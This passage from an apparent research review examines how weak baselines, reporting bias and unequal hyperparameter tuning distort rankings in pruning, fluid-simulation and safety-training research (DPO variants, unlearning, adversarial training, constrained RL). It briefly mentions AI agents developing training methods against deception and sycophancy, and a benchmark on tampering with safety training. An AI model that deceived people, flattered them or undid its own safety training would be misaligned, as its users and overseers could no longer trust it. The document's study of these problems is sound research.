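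Blalock and colleagues counted how often comparisons were missing from 81 pruning papers, rather than how often they were weak. More than a quarter of the papers had no comparison with an earlier pruning method, and another quarter had only one. Dozens of methods never appeared in any later paper's comparison. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 of them. Even published counts of the operations needed to run AlexNet, a standard network, ranged from 371 million to 1.5 billion.

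Readers therefore could not rank the methods from published results. Many papers reported the change in accuracy after pruning to make results comparable, but Blalock and colleagues showed that this can mislead. They trained the same network design at two learning rates and pruned both versions in two ways. Pruning across the whole network was always at least as good as pruning layer by layer when both started from the same trained network, but the layer-by-layer method could appear better when the starting networks differed.

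These counts don't show how many of the claimed improvements were false. The survey did find consistent evidence that pruning works, and that many methods beat random pruning when removing a large share of the weights.

### Fluid equations

Simulating a fluid means solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as velocity change across space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many papers describe neural networks trained to produce the answer faster.

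McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, judged such papers by two rules: compare the network and the solver at equal accuracy or equal running time, and use a solver that is efficient for the equation. Breaking the first rule can by itself produce a large apparent speedup. In two dimensions, halving a grid's resolution leaves a quarter of the cells, and the solver can often take time steps twice as long, so it does about an eighth of the work. Going from 64 × 64 cells to 8 × 8 therefore reduces the work by a factor of about 512. If a network is only as accurate as the solver on the 8 × 8 grid, comparing it with the solver on the 64 × 64 grid overstates its speedup by that factor.

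McGreivy and Hakim searched the publications of 258 researchers and the papers citing two key articles, up to April 2023. They found 82 papers that compared a network's speed with a standard solver's on a fluid-related equation, and 76 of these claimed that the network was faster. Of the 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the two rules, 14 followed both and 2 were uncertain. Their table shows at least 41 failures on equal accuracy and 25 on efficient solvers, so authors could have avoided the more common mistake without specialist knowledge of solvers. Papers that followed both rules tended to claim smaller gains.

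The second rule depends on the reviewers' expertise, but they generally gave papers the benefit of the doubt. They also tested some of their judgments by rerunning ten papers with stronger baselines. The solver outperformed the network in seven cases, and the network's advantage shrank in the other three. The most cited paper had reported a speedup of up to 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times against a better solver on a 7 × 7 grid. In another case, a network reported as 12 times faster was 35 to 500 times slower. These ten were mostly highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the field.

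### Results that authors leave out

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for reporting bias, the tendency to publish or emphasise favourable results. In a random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

McGreivy and Hakim then compared the 76 papers with a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy the equation directly. These networks are much slower than standard solvers at this task, and they argue that researchers in the area know this. Speed or compute use relative to a solver appeared in the abstracts of 80% of the 76 papers and 8% of the papers on physics-informed networks.

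This contrast is weaker than it looks, because a paper could enter the first group only if it reported a speed comparison. In the second group, only seven papers reported one, and five of those had it in the abstract (71%, close to the first group's 80%). More importantly, the other 53 of that group's 60 papers never mentioned the comparison. Some of these researchers may have been interested in something other than speed, but someone who read only their papers would not learn that the method is slow.

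### What authors say about their tuning

Authors often leave tuning out of their papers, so Bouthillier and Varoquaux asked them about it directly in their 2020 *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*. The response rates at these two leading machine learning conferences were 35.6% and 48.6%, respectively.

The vast majority of respondents whose papers included experiments had tuned their hyperparameters, almost half of them by hand. They typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs. Trying every combination of three values for four hyperparameters would take 81 runs. Most respondents said they had also tuned their baselines, and they typically had about four baselines.

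The last answer and the high rates of weak baselines in other surveys can both be true. An author who tried 40 settings for a new method and three for each baseline could honestly say they had tuned the baselines. Authors who had neglected their baselines may also have been less likely to reply. It would be more informative to ask authors how many trials each method received and to check a sample of their answers against experiment logs.

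### A test of how much tuning alone can add

More recent evidence suggests that leading published models are often reasonably well tuned. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents, which write code and run experiments on their own, to improve the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks. The team first reproduced each model and checked how its developers had set its hyperparameters. The developers had used an explicit search for seven models, other tuning on validation data for three, and fixed settings for the other ten.

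The agent Claude Opus 4.6 improved the models by 10.4% on average, with eight GPUs and 12 hours per run. To see how much of this came from tuning, Zhong and colleagues repeated the task on six benchmarks with the same agent and budget, but allowed only a search over the hyperparameters in the model's configuration file. Random search or a Bayesian method chose the values, and the agent could not change the loss, the network or any other part of the design. The table compares the result with the average of four unrestricted runs.

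| Benchmark | Published model already tuned? | Unrestricted gain | Gain from tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | yes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | no | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | no | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | yes | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | yes | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | yes | 47.9% | 4.6% |

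Tuning recovered almost half of the gain on the two benchmarks whose models had fixed settings, and about a tenth on CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta. The shares differ mainly because the agent found much larger improvements of other kinds on Mars-Bench, where it replaced parts of the network, and on PFDelta, where it changed the loss. The two largest gains from tuning (last column) were on models that developers had already tuned, so the higher shares aren't evidence that the untuned models had more to gain from it.

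The test covers only six benchmarks, with one tuning-only result for each. The 96 GPU-hour budget allowed about 56 training runs on DART-Eval but only 21 on ATAT, so some searches were short. Zhong and colleagues also selected benchmarks strictly for usable code, data and baselines, accepting 10 of 497 candidates from one conference track. The figure of one half is therefore not an estimate of how many published models are tuned in general.

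The test also covers only the best model on each benchmark, so it cannot show whether the older methods that model beat were tuned fairly. It is more useful for judging reruns that retune only the baselines, because it suggests how much the new method loses by keeping its published settings. A loss of up to about 5% could change which method wins a close comparison, such as NeuMF against matrix factorization, but not one with a large gap, such as CDL's.

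### Which reruns get published

Reruns are subject to selection too. A rerun that confirms a published ranking is probably harder to publish than one showing that years of progress were an illusion. Nobody knows how many confirmations remain unpublished, but their absence could distort the apparent rate of weak baselines considerably. Suppose 20 of 100 published comparisons have a weak baseline. If researchers rerun and publish half of those 20, but only a tenth of the 80 sound ones, the literature will contain 10 reruns that found a weak baseline and 8 that did not. Weak baselines would then appear in 56% of published reruns, almost three times the true rate of 20%.

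Researchers who rerun a comparison also have many of the same choices to make as the original authors, and may put less effort into a method they doubt. Kharazmi and colleagues tested ways of making search results more varied and found that a gain over a weak baseline did not reliably predict a gain over a strong one. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2017 study by Akcay and others found that such gains did carry over after better tuning. Yang and colleagues themselves added five neural models to a strong baseline, and only one gave a significant improvement. They used another group's implementations and acknowledged that their findings apply only to those versions.

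### How to sample for an unbiased rate

To get an unbiased estimate of how common weak baselines are, researchers would start from a complete list, such as every paper at certain conferences in a given year that claims a new method beats an older one. They would draw papers from it at random, and fix the tuning budget and the definition of a weak baseline before running anything. They would then retune both methods in each paper, ideally with search ranges suggested by the original authors, and publish every result. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study before the results exist. This would remove the incentive to find a striking failure.

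About 96 papers would be enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Papers that nobody can rerun are a bigger problem than sample size, because they may differ from the rest. In the 2021 recommender study, simple methods, including linear models, beat 11 of the 12 models the team could test, but 14 other papers lacked usable code or data. The share of all 26 that simple methods would beat could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 96%.

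Retraining 96 pairs of methods would be expensive. Researchers could spend less by classifying several hundred papers with written rules like those for fluid equations, then rerunning the experiments from a random subset of each category. If the reruns showed that a tenth of the papers rated sound had weak baselines, and that a fifth of those rated weak did not, researchers could use these error rates to correct their estimate of how common weak baselines are.

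## Controlled comparisons of safety training methods

Researchers have also run controlled comparisons of safety training methods. The most useful cover preference training and unlearning for language models, adversarial training for image classifiers, and constrained reinforcement learning. Many of the preference training experiments tested models on mathematics or conversation, so their results are evidence about the training algorithms but only indirect evidence about safety.

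### Preference training and its many losses

Developers use preference training to make language models more helpful and to teach them to decline harmful requests. DPO, the most common method, uses pairs of better and worse answers and compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model. Let w be the natural logarithm of the better answer's probability divided by its probability under the frozen copy, and let l be the same quantity for the worse answer. The loss is

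L = −ln σ(β(w − l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

At the start of training, w and l are both 0, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1 and to 0.41 when β is 0.5. With a smaller β, the model therefore has to move further from its starting point to reach the same loss.

Many papers have proposed changes to this formula. IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, which gives w − l a fixed target. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad. ORPO combines preference training with imitation of the better answer. SimPO drops the frozen copy and compares the two answers by their average log-probability per token, with a target margin γ between them.

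### A hundred runs at one learning rate

In the March 2026 study described earlier, Li found none of 19 variants significantly better than plain DPO. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of the 20 losses, using preference pairs from the model's own attempts at mathematics problems. Plain DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. Only SimPO differed significantly from it, scoring 11.5 points lower.

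The test could detect only large differences. A typical variant's scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points across runs. With five runs each and a significance threshold of 0.0026, such a variant would have needed a lead of about 6 points to count as significantly better. The test would usually have missed a gain of 3 points.

The results are harder to interpret because of a bug. The training code did not pass the seed to the data shuffler, and 12 of the 20 losses ended with identical final values for all five seeds. After fixing this, Li retrained five methods with three working seeds each. IPO scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6. Welch's test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.007, which is above the threshold for 19 comparisons but below the threshold for the rerun's four comparisons with DPO (0.0125). At least one variant may have beaten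 DPO under these conditions.

The larger problem is the equal-settings design, which used a learning rate of 0.000001 for every loss. Li describes the other settings as each method's published defaults, but SimPO ran with β = 0.1, the value used for DPO. β is on a different scale in each method, because DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole answer and SimPO averages them per token. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, SimPO reaches its margin only when the better answer's tokens are on average about 148 (e⁵) times as probable as the worse answer's. With β = 2, a factor of 1.28 is enough. SimPO's last place is therefore weak evidence against the method.

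Li argues that tuning each variant would probably not change the conclusion, because none of them won. But a null result at one learning rate doesn't show what would happen at others, where the ranking can change, as it did for PiSSA and LoRA. Li also likens the result to the rerun of GAN losses, but the tuned scores for those losses differed considerably on some datasets.

### Why the ranking changed with model size

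Li also compared a smaller group of methods at several model sizes. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning trains on correct solutions instead of preference pairs.

| Method | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
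| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Li calls this a complete inversion, which is nearly accurate, since only one of the ten pairs of methods, IPO and KTO, keeps its order. A researcher who chose the best-performing method on the small model would have picked the worst of the five for the large one.

Much of the reversal at 7 billion weights arises because the scores in the table require a particular answer format. Under a looser rule that also accepts other formats, SimPO's score falls by 4.9 points and supervised fine-tuning's rises by 3.9, shrinking the gap between them from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The model trained with SimPO had mainly learned to present its answers in the expected format, which is useful but is weak evidence of mathematical ability.

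The shared learning rate may also have contributed. The largest models used LoRA but kept the same rate, 0.000001. In the LoRA comparison by Lee and colleagues, the best rate for a small Gemma model was about 600 times higher. Supervised fine-tuning gained only 0.6 points at 7 billion weights, as one would expect if training had hardly changed the model. But LoRA and full training gave similar results at this rate on a model with 3 billion weights, so the low rate is probably not the whole explanation.

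None of these scores measures safety, and Li did not test whether any model refused harmful requests. Even on harder mathematics, the differences between methods almost disappeared. Five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other on the 5,000 problems of the MATH benchmark, which is less than the sampling error of a single score.

### Studies that tuned each preference method

Two studies from 2024 tuned each method separately, though neither gave every method the same budget. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on correct solutions paired with copies whose digits they had changed. On GSM8K, DPO scored 58.9%, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. They conclude that the variants do not improve on DPO even after extensive tuning of each method.

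The appendix describes a less even search. Lahlou and colleagues tuned DPO's optimizer, learning rate, training length and β. For IPO and KTO they varied β but kept DPO's learning rate and training length. ORPO got its own search over three learning rates and six values of its main setting, and the lowest value of each gave the best result. That result was almost the same as the supervised model's (55.42% against 55.43%), so the search may have found a setting that changed very little. The tuning also used GSM8K test accuracy. DPO, which had a more thorough search than IPO, beat it by 2.5 points, or 33 of 1,319 problems.

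Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring safety in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They compared DPO, SimPO and their own LN-DPO, which divides DPO's log-probabilities by the length of the answer. They trained models on pairs of answers labelled for safety, then tested them on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness from a different dataset. A separate reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scored the answers.

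DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed similarly at their best settings. DPO's average reward was 1.6, and LN-DPO's and SimPO's were 0.3% and 2.7% higher. Further from the best settings, DPO did worse than the other two. In direct comparisons, the best DPO model was roughly level with the best SimPO model, but DPO did clearly worse when Ahrabian and colleagues compared the models at each method's 75th percentile. They recommend SimPO as a starting point because it is easier to tune.

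However, the search covered 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings, 6 of LN-DPO's and 5 of DPO's. All three methods had the same choices of learning rate and training length. If every combination had been equally good, SimPO would have had the highest score 69% of the time because it had 24 of the 35 combinations. The 75th-percentile result does not depend on the number of trials in this way, but it does depend on how many poor settings each grid contains. The study is therefore good evidence that the methods perform similarly when tuned, but weaker evidence about which is easiest to tune.

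The study is also only partly relevant to safety, because a single reward for helpfulness and harmlessness can rise when answers become more useful, even if the model refuses no more harmful requests than before. The study used about 86,000 GPU-hours but covered only one language model and one training dataset.

### DPO settings do not transfer between datasets

A cheaper approach would be to tune a method once and reuse the settings. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested this for plain DPO on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model with the same nine combinations of learning rate and β on two preference datasets. To measure the cost of reusing a setting, they calculated its regret:

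regret = (best score − score of the reused setting) / (best score − worst score)

A regret of 0 means that the reused setting is still the best of the nine, and 1 means that it is the worst. Applying the best setting from one dataset to the other gave a regret of 0 for the smallest model, 0.25 for the model with 1.7 billion weights, 0.67 for the one with 4 billion, and 1 for the two largest.

The choice of settings also mattered more than whether to use DPO. In the full search at 4 billion weights, the best and worst settings differed by 295 Elo points, meaning the better model would win 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the supervised model was 176 points. The worst settings left the model worse than before DPO.

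Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings of the nine settings also changed with model size. On conversation benchmarks, the rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights agreed, as did those at 4 billion and above, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. This makes Li's ranking at 7 billion weights harder to interpret. A single learning rate may have suited one loss on the small model and another on the large one, so the order could reverse even if the tuned methods would rank the same at both sizes.

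Validation loss was a poor guide to the best setting. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss performed worst on the conversation benchmarks. At 4 billion parameters, those benchmarks favoured a learning rate of 0.0000004, while tests of knowledge and reasoning favoured one five times higher. A team that tunes for conversation may therefore choose different settings from one that tunes for another goal. This might also be true of tuning for safety, but the study included no safety benchmark.

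The exact regret figures are uncertain because each setting had only one training run and some of the best-performing values were at the edge of the grid. The study also covers only two datasets and does not test how DPO's variants respond to the same change. Still, it gives good reason not to reuse DPO settings from general conversation data when training on refusals.

### Unlearning with shared settings

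Unlearning trains a model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The data are a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains related material it should keep. The simplest method that uses both, gradient difference, minimises

L = −(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

The first term makes the model perform worse on the forget set, and λ sets the weight given to preserving everything else. Other methods change one of these parts. KL minimisation penalises any change in the model's predictions on retained material. RMU pushes the network's internal representation of forget-set material towards a random direction.

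Unlearning may be used to remove personal information, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge from a model. Only experiments on dangerous knowledge measure safety in the usual sense, but many of the same algorithms are used for all three.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines unlearning in models that accept both images and text. It reports that five of eight earlier benchmarks used the same settings for every method, and shows that this can mislead. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly beat KL minimisation, which had almost no effect, but at 0.00005 KL minimisation won by a wide margin.

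They then searched for settings separately for each of nine methods on two models. The targets were real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models had learned in their original training. Each concept had separate examples for training and testing. The table averages six test scores from the study, which cover questions with and without images. A good method has a low forget score and a high retain score.

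| Method | LLaVA, forget | LLaVA, retain | Qwen3-VL, forget | Qwen3-VL, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61 | 57 | 73 | 71 |
| Gradient difference (2022) | 2 | 63 | 8 | 61 |
| SCRUB (2023) | 37 | 68 | 16 | 75 |
| KL minimisation (2024) | 24 | 58 | 71 | 72 |
| RMU (2024) | 33 | 51 | 38 | 69 |
| NPO (2024) | 44 | 44 | 36 | 35 |
| MANU (2025) | 42 | 46 | 34 | 55 |

Gradient difference ranked first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL, behind SCRUB, another older method. SCRUB trains the model to diverge from a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and match it on the retain set. MANU, which removes selected neurons, had outperformed gradient difference on an earlier benchmark that used shared settings. That benchmark also used invented people, whom the models had learned about only through recent fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues found that models lose recently learned facts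 much faster than facts from their original training, so the change of task may partly explain the reversal.

Gradient difference's high average also hides some damage. On LLaVA, the method reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained images from 72% to 48%. Its average still rose above the starting level because training on the retain set made the model much better at other question formats. This gain raises the method's rank, although unlearning only needs to preserve existing abilities.

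Tuning each method separately was better than using shared settings, but the search was small. It tried four learning rates for most methods, and on Qwen3-VL the highest rate tried worked best for six of the eight methods that have a learning rate. KL minimisation came seventh on Qwen3-VL, where its range stopped at 0.00002 and the model forgot almost nothing. On LLaVA its range extended to 0.00005, the search selected that value, and the method came third. Its low rank on Qwen3-VL may therefore reflect the search range more than the method. Each configuration used only one seed.

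After RMU, Qwen3-VL answered only 2.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly when it had to recognise the target in an image, but 84% when the question named the target in words. The model had kept its knowledge of the target but lost the link between the picture and the name. A safety team that tested only with images would wrongly conclude that RMU had removed the knowledge.

### How the selection rule changes the unlearning ranking

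Even when every method gets the same number of trials, researchers need a rule for choosing the best one. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gave eight methods 27 trials each on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. It scored forgetting, utility and privacy. The privacy score is high when the model treats the forgotten text the way a model never trained on it would.

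They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. The last column of the table gives the harmonic mean of only their forgetting and utility scores.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
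| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Removing privacy from the score moves gradient difference from last of the eight methods to first, and SimNPO from first to sixth, even though the trained models are the same.

Dorna and colleagues' tuning procedure probably made this contrast larger. Measuring privacy requires a reference model trained without the forgotten text, which a developer would not normally have. Dorna and colleagues therefore chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, then included privacy in the final ranking. This procedure favours settings that cause as much forgetting as possible, but a good privacy score requires the model to match one that never saw the text. A milder setting of gradient difference might have scored much better overall.

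The right rule depends on the purpose. After a request to delete personal data, the model should ideally behave as if it had never seen the data. A model that had never seen it scored only 0.31 for forgetting on this benchmark, so a score of 0.97 suggests too much forgetting. For dangerous knowledge, more forgetting may be acceptable and privacy matters less, so the ranking without privacy is arguably more relevant, although facts about invented authors are a poor stand-in for that knowledge. The privacy measures were also the least robust of the 12 that Dorna and colleagues examined, partly because harmless changes such as storing the weights with less precision could alter them.

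*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) plots the whole trade-off between forgetting and utility for each method, instead of choosing a single setting, and ranks the methods by the area under the curve. Part of the comparison concerns safety, because the eight test cases include hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, where the target is to answer four-option questions no better than chance (25%). The paper's own method, PINT, had the best average rank. An independent rerun would make this result more convincing, because Shkabrii and colleagues ran the comparison themselves.

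### Unequal budgets in recent unlearning papers

Some unlearning researchers now report their searches in enough detail to compare the methods' budgets. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) trained 150 configurations across ten methods. Plain gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the forget set, got 3 configurations, gradient difference got 9, and NPO and RMU got 27 each. If gradient ascent and NPO were equally good and their trials varied independently, NPO's best score would be higher 90% of the time.

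*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gave every method 100 configurations with five seeds each. This equalises the number of trials but not how finely the search covers each hyperparameter. Gradient ascent was tested with ten learning rates and ten training lengths, while gradient difference was tested with two learning rates, five training lengths and ten values of λ. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) used searches of up to 500 trials and also gave each run roughly the same computation.

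The cost of evaluation can limit hyperparameter search more than the cost of training. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), one full evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the language models that judged the answers, so evaluating 100 configurations would cost $18,000 per method. The study therefore tuned each method on a cheaper score and saved the full evaluation for the final models. This works well only if the two scores favour similar settings. Reusing settings from earlier work is also risky because, according to *UnlearningSoup* (2026), settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another.

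### Adversarial training of image classifiers

An image classifier can make mistakes when someone changes a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training on the worst permitted change to each image. If x is an image, y its correct label and δ a change no larger than ε, the method looks for the weights that minimise

average over the images of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

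Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under such changes. Unlike a mathematics score, robust accuracy measures the safety property the training is meant to produce, though only for one narrow kind of failure.

Many papers after 2017 reported improvements on basic adversarial training. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that stopping the basic method at the right time matched the gains of almost all of them. Ordinary classifiers often keep improving during long training, or at least do not get much worse. Adversarially trained classifiers reached their best robust test accuracy soon after the first reduction in learning rate and then declined, even as they kept improving on the training images.

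Training length was therefore a hyperparameter that researchers had set differently for different methods. The published result for TRADES, one of the best-known improvements, came from a run that ended just after the learning rate first fell, while the basic method's usual score came from the end of a longer run. Rice and colleagues also showed that researchers could use separate validation images to choose a good stopping point, so the basic method's improvement did not depend on using the test set to choose when to stop.

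Pang and colleagues (2020) found similar problems with other settings when they examined the code for dozens of methods in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Basic settings such as weight decay were highly inconsistent. A slightly different weight decay could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%, which may be more than a new method adds. Several existing methods performed better with a common set of well-chosen settings.

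Robust accuracy has still improved since then, and more training data has been an important reason. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues (2023) added images from a newer diffusion model to the training data, which raised the best result on CIFAR-10 by more than four points. As with GANs, some large gains came from changing something other than the loss function, which most of the earlier papers had tried to improve.

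### Constrained reinforcement learning

An agent trained only to maximise reward may damage its surroundings on the way to its goal. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate cost for unsafe events, such as collisions, and a limit d on the average cost per attempt. The agent should get as much reward as possible without exceeding the limit. A simple approach, the Lagrangian method, turns this into one objective:

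maximise return − λ × (cost − d)

During training, the algorithm raises λ when the cost is above the limit d and lowers it when the cost is below d, but never lets it fall below zero. If the limit is 25 and the agent's cost is 40, the penalty grows until safer behaviour gets more reward after the penalty is subtracted. Researchers can add this rule to an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or TRPO.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, is a more elaborate method that calculates each update so that the new policy should stay approximately within the limit. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The Lagrangian versions generally kept costs near the limit, while CPO often exceeded it. The result is more credible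 because Achiam also led the CPO paper and had no obvious reason to favour the Lagrangian methods.

This comparison measures safety directly, since the cost counts unsafe events. Return alone cannot rank the methods, because an agent that ignores the hazards can reach more goals. A high return may therefore mean that the algorithm failed to enforce the limit.

The simple method has weaknesses too. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that λ can react too late and then overshoot, so the agent repeatedly breaks the limit during training. They reduced these violations by using a rule from control engineering that also responds to how fast the cost is changing. A fair comparison therefore has to tune the speed at which λ changes.

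Newer benchmarks make such comparisons easier to run. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) provides a wider range of tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. Shared code removes some of the differences that made TRPO's baseline scores unreliable, but researchers who run all 16 algorithms at the library's default settings would still be comparing them at equal settings.

### How much safety scores vary

All these comparisons assume that the final test gives stable results, which is doubtful for language models. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can weaken its safety training, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser et al., 2025) tested how reliably a safety benchmark measures this effect, and found surprisingly large differences between results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning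 setup.

If researchers fine-tune one model with a new safety method and another with a baseline, then report a single safety score for each, the difference between the scores may be due to chance variation. Repeating each run with new seeds would reveal only part of that variation.

Even when two safety methods are tuned equally, a test too weak to expose one method's failures can give the wrong ranking. In *TamperBench*, a benchmark of how well safety training survives later changes to a model, defended models looked much weaker once the testers tuned their tests.

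## What a fair comparison of safety training methods would require

The reruns in other fields suggest an argument about safety training methods. It rests on four premises:

1. A safety method's results depend strongly on its hyperparameters.
2. Authors tune their own method more than the baselines.
3. The score that guides the tuning measures what matters.
4. Rankings found on models that researchers can afford to retrain many times also hold for the models people use.

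Published rankings of safety methods are unreliable if results depend on settings and authors tune some methods more than others. The evidence gives good reason to distrust these rankings, but less reason to expect that equal tuning alone would correct them. An equal-budget reassessment would produce better rankings only if the score used for tuning and the model size were also adequate.

### Evidence for each premise

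The experiments on adversarial training, unlearning and DPO showed that results depend on settings, although the DPO study by Mahadik and colleagues measured conversation and general ability, not safety.

The evidence that authors favour their own safety methods is mostly indirect. *Learning What to Forget* gave each unlearning method 50 trials on a model with 1 billion weights, then tried five learning rates on a model with 8 billion. On a 100-point scale that subtracts lost knowledge from successful forgetting, RMU, a method from 2024, scored 85.9. Several newer methods scored lower, including SimNPO (62.8) and SatImp (75.6), which contradicts earlier papers. Those papers probably tuned RMU poorly, but the result doesn't show how many trials they gave their own methods. The budgets in this study were not fully equal either, because its own method, which scored highest (91.7), also benefited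 from design experiments that did not count towards the 50 trials.

The score used to choose a method's settings often fails to measure what matters. When Mahadik and colleagues chose DPO settings by validation loss, the average regret on conversation benchmarks was 0.62, meaning the chosen settings landed more than halfway from the best score to the worst. The tuning score in *Learning What to Forget*, a measure of word-for-word recall that takes little compute, could also be misleading. On the smaller model, FUNDIAL nearly tied with the study's own method on this measure (0.712 against 0.717), but scored less than half as high when a language model judged the answers (35.4 against 78.1).

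Rankings on small models may not hold for larger ones. Li's ranking of preference methods almost reversed between two model sizes. Unlearning rankings were more stable. *Learning What to Forget* ran eight methods on the same task at 1 and 8 billion weights, and 23 of the 28 pairs kept their order. The same three methods led at both sizes, but NPO fell from fourth to seventh. These were single runs, and many deployed models are far larger than 8 billion weights.

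In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The chosen methods still reduced the failures in models up to 4.7 times as large. However, at the larger size they compared the methods with the untrained model, not with rival methods, so the results don't show whether the methods would keep their ranking on larger models.

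### Comparing methods that have two goals

A safety method should make a model safer and keep it useful, and most methods have a setting that trades one for the other. Comparing a cautious setting of one method with a mild setting of another is therefore weak evidence about which method is better. A fair comparison can use trade-off curves, which show the best safety each method can reach at each level of usefulness, or it can match the methods on one goal and compare them on the other.

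Shkabrii and colleagues needed about 2,400 settings and 2,000 GPU-hours to draw such curves for seven unlearning methods. The area under a curve is 1 if a method reaches the target level of forgetting without losing any utility. Their own method, PINT, averaged an area of 0.95 across the benchmarks, and the best baseline averaged 0.90.

A curve like this is also subject to the selection effect. Because it keeps only the best settings, extra trials can raise it but never lower it. Shkabrii and colleagues extended each method's search until it covered the full range from almost no forgetting to the target, without fixing the number of settings. They fixed the number only on a benchmark where models had to forget random noise added to some of their training examples, and there every method got nine runs. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, and the best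 baseline kept 63%. A larger number of trials cannot explain this lead, which was PINT's largest on any benchmark.

Matching the methods on one goal takes less work, but the match has to be close. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how much general knowledge models kept at "comparable" levels of forgetting. Its method, SAGO, changes how training combines the updates for forgetting and for retention. The table shows results for one unlearning loss on hazardous biology. Guessing would score 25% on both tests.

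| Version | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary training | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| With PCGrad, an older way to combine updates | 28.7% | 56.4% |
| With SAGO | 28.2% | 57.4% |

SAGO beat PCGrad on both goals, so that comparison needs no matching, although the lead is small. SAGO's 31-point lead over ordinary training is harder to interpret. Ordinary training removed slightly more hazardous knowledge but also nearly all general knowledge, and a milder setting might have kept much more general knowledge. Testing ordinary training at several strengths would show how much of the lead remains when it scores 28% on the hazardous questions.

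Some researchers combine the goals into a single score, which can hide the trade-off. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) scores safety methods for image generators on safety, obedience to the prompt, image quality and robustness, then takes the harmonic mean. It rescales image quality so that the worst method in the comparison gets a value near zero, such as 0.001. That method's overall score then cannot exceed about 0.004, even if its images are only slightly worse than the others'. Adding a method with poor image quality could therefore change the ranking of the rest.

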